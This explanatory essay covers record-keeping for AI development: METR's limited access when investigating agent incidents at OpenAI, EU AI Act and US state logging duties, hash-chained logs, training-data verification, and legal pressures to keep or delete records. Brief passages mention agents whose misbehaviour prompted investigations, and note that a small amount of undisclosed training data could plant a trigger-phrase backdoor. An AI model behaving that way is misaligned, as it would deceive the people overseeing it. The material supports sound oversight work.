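METR described what such an investigation should involve shortly before its own began. The table compares its proposals, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what METR had at OpenAI.

| What METR proposes | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
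| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automatic searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

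Without that access, the researchers could describe what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but could not determine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the main model would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to be able to retrain models without particular parts of the training data, which could help identify a cause.

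METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader. Anthropic says METR will have eight weeks to investigate the four breaches, with an option to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information.

Access is of limited use if the company never made the necessary records. To check a claim about training, a reviewer needs samples of what the reward code received, because the design documents describe only what it should have received. To check a safety filter, the reviewer needs to know which exchanges the filter examined and which it blocked. To reconstruct what an agent did, the reviewer needs exact times and a copy of the transcript that the agent can't alter.

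Companies also need to record smaller incidents as they happen. In 2025, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, because this would make any report of finding none of concern more convincing.

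## What are developers required to record, and why might they keep less?

The law already requires some developers to keep some of the records that outside reviewers need. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which separates records of how a developer built a system from logs of what the system does in use.

### Development records and operating logs

The Act's strictest record-keeping rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit. If a company used the invented team's model to mark school entrance exams, the system would probably be high-risk. Article 11 would then require the company to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep that documentation up to date.

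The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a company to record its key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them. The company must describe how it obtained, selected and cleaned the training data, explain why its performance measures are appropriate, and keep test logs and test reports that the responsible people have signed and dated. It must also describe relevant changes to the system over its lifetime.

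This would cover Ruth's removal of the faulty problems, and Tomasz's smaller steps if the company considered them a key design choice. But the list doesn't include the options a team rejected, the result it expected or the runs it abandoned. It also doesn't specify when a team has to write down its reasons, so somebody could write them all in the last week before the product goes on sale, when the results are known and memories of what the team expected have already shifted.

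Operating logs come under a different rule. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it functioned. For the exam system, such a log might show when the system marked a particular paper and which model version it used, but it wouldn't show why the team had trained that version on the cleaned data.

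The company must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. It must keep automatic logs for at least six months, though other laws, particularly those on personal data, may change that minimum, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. If a pupil challenged a mark a year later, the company might still have a record of its reasons for the design but not of how the system had marked that paper.

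These high-risk duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

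Many developers will probably have to change what they log. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* examined 85 GitHub projects whose developers showed some concern for responsible AI. Of 5,733 calls to specialised software libraries, 89.3% concerned privacy and only 2.1% fairness. It found that developers did not log measures of fairness. Annex IV requires measures of potentially discriminatory effects. Most of these projects are probably not high-risk systems, so the study doesn't show that anyone is breaking the law.

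### General-purpose models

Different duties have applied to general-purpose models, such as large language models, since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to document how they trained and tested the model and its evaluation results, keep this documentation current, and give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents, which again include the key design choices and the reasons for them.

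Developers don't have to prepare this documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and certain other details, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act also exempts research and development before a model or system goes on the market. The invented team could therefore make all 240 runs without having to record them, as long as nobody turned the result into a product.

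Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), its transparency chapter covers documentation for all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter adds more for those with systemic risk. The transparency chapter includes a standard form where developers record how and why they made key design choices. Companies that sign the code also agree to keep earlier versions of the form for ten years, so a later reader could see whether the stated reasons had changed.

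The safety and security chapter comes closest to requiring decision records. Companies that sign it agree to keep track of their key decisions in assessing and reducing systemic risks, and of how they justify certain choices of method. They don't have to keep this information in one place, and may compile it when the authorities ask. A company could therefore meet its commitment with messages scattered across chat channels, as long as someone can still find and understand them.

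### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly about policies. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years.

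If a developer significantly changes its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require a similar explanation for changes to training methods. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer has good reason to keep the evidence behind anything it publishes on the subject.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach much more closely and focuses on published policies, summaries of risk and incident reports. The earlier wording would have been more useful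 to a reviewer who doubted a result, because a summary rarely contains enough detail to repeat a test.

### What researchers want companies to measure

Researchers who study AI's role in AI development want records that these laws don't require. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures, one of which resembles a decision record. Whenever a company made a high-stakes decision, such as starting a large training run, the people involved would answer a short survey on whether AI had suggested the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the documents or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They would also describe how anyone had checked the AI's work. A company could add these questions to its existing approval process, so that staff answered them while they still remembered the details.

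Chan and colleagues also want companies to take random samples of AI-generated code and analysis and record who reviewed each one, what defects it had and when they were found. If reviewers catch 80 of the 100 known defects in a sample one year and only 60 of 100 the next, they may be falling behind, although neither figure would include defects that nobody ever finds. Chan and colleagues also want companies to list what AI systems may do without human approval. They point out that such a list may not match practice, since managers can grant exceptions and people may approve requests without reading them.

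Economists have asked for different figures. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study whether AI's contribution to AI research could make progress keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
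- how much a more capable model adds to research effort
- how much better algorithms add to a model's capability.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first quantity at 1 and the third at 6.5, so the second must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the process to sustain itself. This means that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For a rough comparison, they combine the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 with a staff survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and conclude that the process isn't yet sustaining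 itself.

The conclusion depends heavily on figures that companies haven't published. The value of 1 for the first quantity comes from assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. But the paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would make the first quantity ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough for progress to sustain itself.

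To settle such questions, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the computing power they have used to train models since 2024, their total research spending, and their spending on experiments and on running AI for research. They found no data on the last of these. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but this is hard to interpret without a starting figure. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would matter much less than one from 0.5% to 50%.

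Companies probably have most of these figures already. Chan and colleagues expect that companies track computing power meticulously to plan and control costs, so publishing the figures should require little new record-keeping. Checking the figures is harder, because a company might understate how much of its research is done by AI if it feared government intervention.

### How an outsider can trust a log

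A reviewer who receives a log from a company has to consider whether somebody changed it before sending it. A hash chain can reveal changes made after an entry was written. The software gives each entry a hash, like those that identify Ruth's data files, computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

In a toy version, a log contains three scores, 47, 49 and 57. To get each new hash, the software multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new score and keeps the last three digits. It starts from zero, so the first hash is 047. The second is 506, from 31 × 47 + 49 = 1,506, and the third is 743, from 31 × 506 + 57 = 15,743. The last column below shows the hashes if somebody later changes the second score to 52.

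| Entry | Score | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 047 | 047 |
| 2 | 49, later 52 | 506 | 509 |
| 3 | 57 | 743 | 836 |

Anyone who wrote down 743 at the time can tell that the log has changed. With this toy rule, someone could easily find false scores that also end in 743. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce much longer codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a false entry that gives the same code as the true one.

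The chain offers little protection while the company holds the only copy, because the company can change an entry and then recompute all the later hashes. To prevent this, it has to give the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator. If it does this every Friday, it can't secretly change anything it logged before the most recent Friday, but it can still rewrite later entries.

The company doesn't have to reveal the log when it submits the hash. An outsider could guess a very short entry, such as a score, by trying every possible value, but the company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry.

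A trusted timestamp works in a similar way. The company sends a hash of the record to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result. This proves that the record existed by then, but it might be older. If Ruth wants to prove that her note isn't older, she can include something nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's closing share prices. The prices and the timestamp together would establish the earliest and latest possible dates for the note.

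Neither method shows that an entry was true or that the log is complete. If Tomasz enters 57 for a run that scored 47, the chain will preserve the wrong score. If he never enters his failed runs, the chain will have no visible gap. Ruth could also predict gains of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points in five separate notes, timestamp each one, and later show only the correct one.

Outsiders can make this kind of selection harder by agreeing in advance on a single log with numbered entries and by checking it against records the company doesn't control, such as the computing provider's bills.

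### Proving what went into a model

Researchers have also looked for ways to check a training log against the model itself. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud describe a procedure in which the developer gives a reviewer the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The reviewer can retrain the model from one checkpoint and see whether the result matches the next.

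Retraining the whole model would take about as much computation as the original run, so a reviewer would normally retrain only a few sections. If a developer had falsified one of fifteen sections and the reviewer chose three at random, the chance of catching it would be 20%. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud therefore add a test that needs less computation. A model tends to do slightly better on examples it has just seen, so if the developer did use the data it claims to have used just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should do unusually well on those examples.

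The tests caught a range of known ways to cheat, but a developer could still add a small amount of undisclosed data without being detected. This weakness is important because even that much data may be enough to train a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase.

An honest developer could also fail the retraining check, because different graphics processors round numbers slightly differently and the differences build up. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh address this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) by having the developer train with extra precision and record how it rounded certain numbers, so that a reviewer with another type of processor can reproduce the training exactly. They demonstrated this with an image classifier and with GPT-2, a language model far smaller than today's leading ones.

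With methods like these, the invented team could give good evidence that it trained a model on Ruth's cleaned file. That evidence would not include her reasons for cleaning the file or any record of other models the team trained and discarded.

### Records as evidence in court

Keeping records takes time, and companies also have legal reasons to keep fewer of them. A candid note may help colleagues understand a decision, but an opponent can also use it against the company in a lawsuit.

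Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, kept a private diary during the company's early years. Elon Musk, another co-founder, later sued OpenAI, claiming that its leaders had misled him about keeping it a non-profit, and his lawyers obtained parts of the diary. In a 2017 entry, Brockman worried that if they said they were committed to the non-profit and then adopted a for-profit structure three months later, the statement would turn out to be a lie. The judge cited Brockman's notes in her January 2026 ruling that a jury should hear the case.

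OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted the diary selectively, and published longer passages for context. Historians would want a record like this, because Brockman wrote down his doubts while he was still deciding what to do. But employees who followed the case might reasonably decide never to write anything like it.

Records of what people knew can also make a lawsuit more expensive. In American copyright cases, a court can normally award up to $30,000 in statutory damages for each work, but up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In a case over 1,000 books, evidence that staff knew they were breaking the law could raise the maximum from $30 million to $150 million.

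Companies sometimes respond by discouraging staff from writing things down. Google trained its employees to be careful about what they wrote, and for years its internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless somebody saved them. This is a reasonable way to avoid careless remarks that look worse in court than they were, but it also removes informal explanations that, in many projects, nobody has recorded elsewhere.

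### Secrecy and privacy

Records can also expose trade secrets. Chan and colleagues rate information about AI's part in major decisions as highly sensitive, because it could reveal a company's strategy. They also note that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for the first stage of training.

This is a better argument for restricting access to records than for not keeping them. Article 53 requires the authorities to keep the documentation they obtain confidential, including any trade secrets. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share their most sensitive figures only with a few outsiders, such as auditors or key government officials. They also recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, which might combine the figures into totals for the whole industry. But an employee may still leak a restricted document, or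 a hacker may steal it, and a company avoids that risk if it never creates the record.

Privacy is a stronger reason to delete some records. European data protection law forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Transcripts of conversations with an AI system may include people's medical or financial details. Chan and colleagues also expect that employees would worry about their privacy if software tracked how they spend their time.

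Keeping less data can conflict with a court's need for evidence. In May 2025, a judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this would harm its users' privacy. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

Many of the records a team needs to understand its project contain no personal data about the public. The invented team could delete the names of the pupils whose exam answers it used for testing and still keep its configurations, its scores and the reasons for its decisions.

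### The risks of deletion

In American federal courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it loses them and can't replace them, the court can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. The court can impose the most severe penalties, such as deciding the case against the company, only if it finds that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

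In 2023, the judge in game developer Epic Games' lawsuit against Google found that Google had failed to preserve disappearing chats it should have kept. He allowed the jury to infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic, though nobody can say how much the missing chats contributed to the verdict.

In 2022, OpenAI deleted two datasets of books. Authors suing the company say the books came from LibGen, a website that distributes pirated copies. OpenAI first said it deleted the datasets because it was no longer using them, but later argued that its reasons were confidential because they involved legal advice. In November 2025, a judge ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion, and OpenAI challenged the order.

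The deletion of the datasets doesn't show which explanation is right, because a team might delete unused data to save space or pirated books for fear of a lawsuit. A dated note from the time giving disuse as the reason would have supported OpenAI's first explanation, although the authors could still have questioned whether it was the real one. A note mentioning legal worries might have helped the authors, or OpenAI might have been able to keep it confidential.

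The duty to preserve evidence applies only to records that exist. A company may face penalties if it deletes its staff's explanations of their decisions after someone threatens to sue, but usually not if the staff never wrote any. Preservation rules may therefore encourage people to write less, unless another law or the company's own policy requires them to record their reasons.

Companies also have legal reasons to keep good records. The NIH guidelines recommend notebooks partly because they help scientists answer false accusations, and records can help machine-learning teams in the same way. Suppose Ruth's team hires somebody from a competitor, which then accuses the team of stealing its method for cleaning data. Developing a method independently is a defence against a claim of trade-secret theft. If Ruth's notes describe the method and the team lodged a hash of them with an outside service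 a month before the new colleague arrived, she can show that the team already had the method. The team would have to show the notes to the court, but it could ask the judge to keep them from the public.
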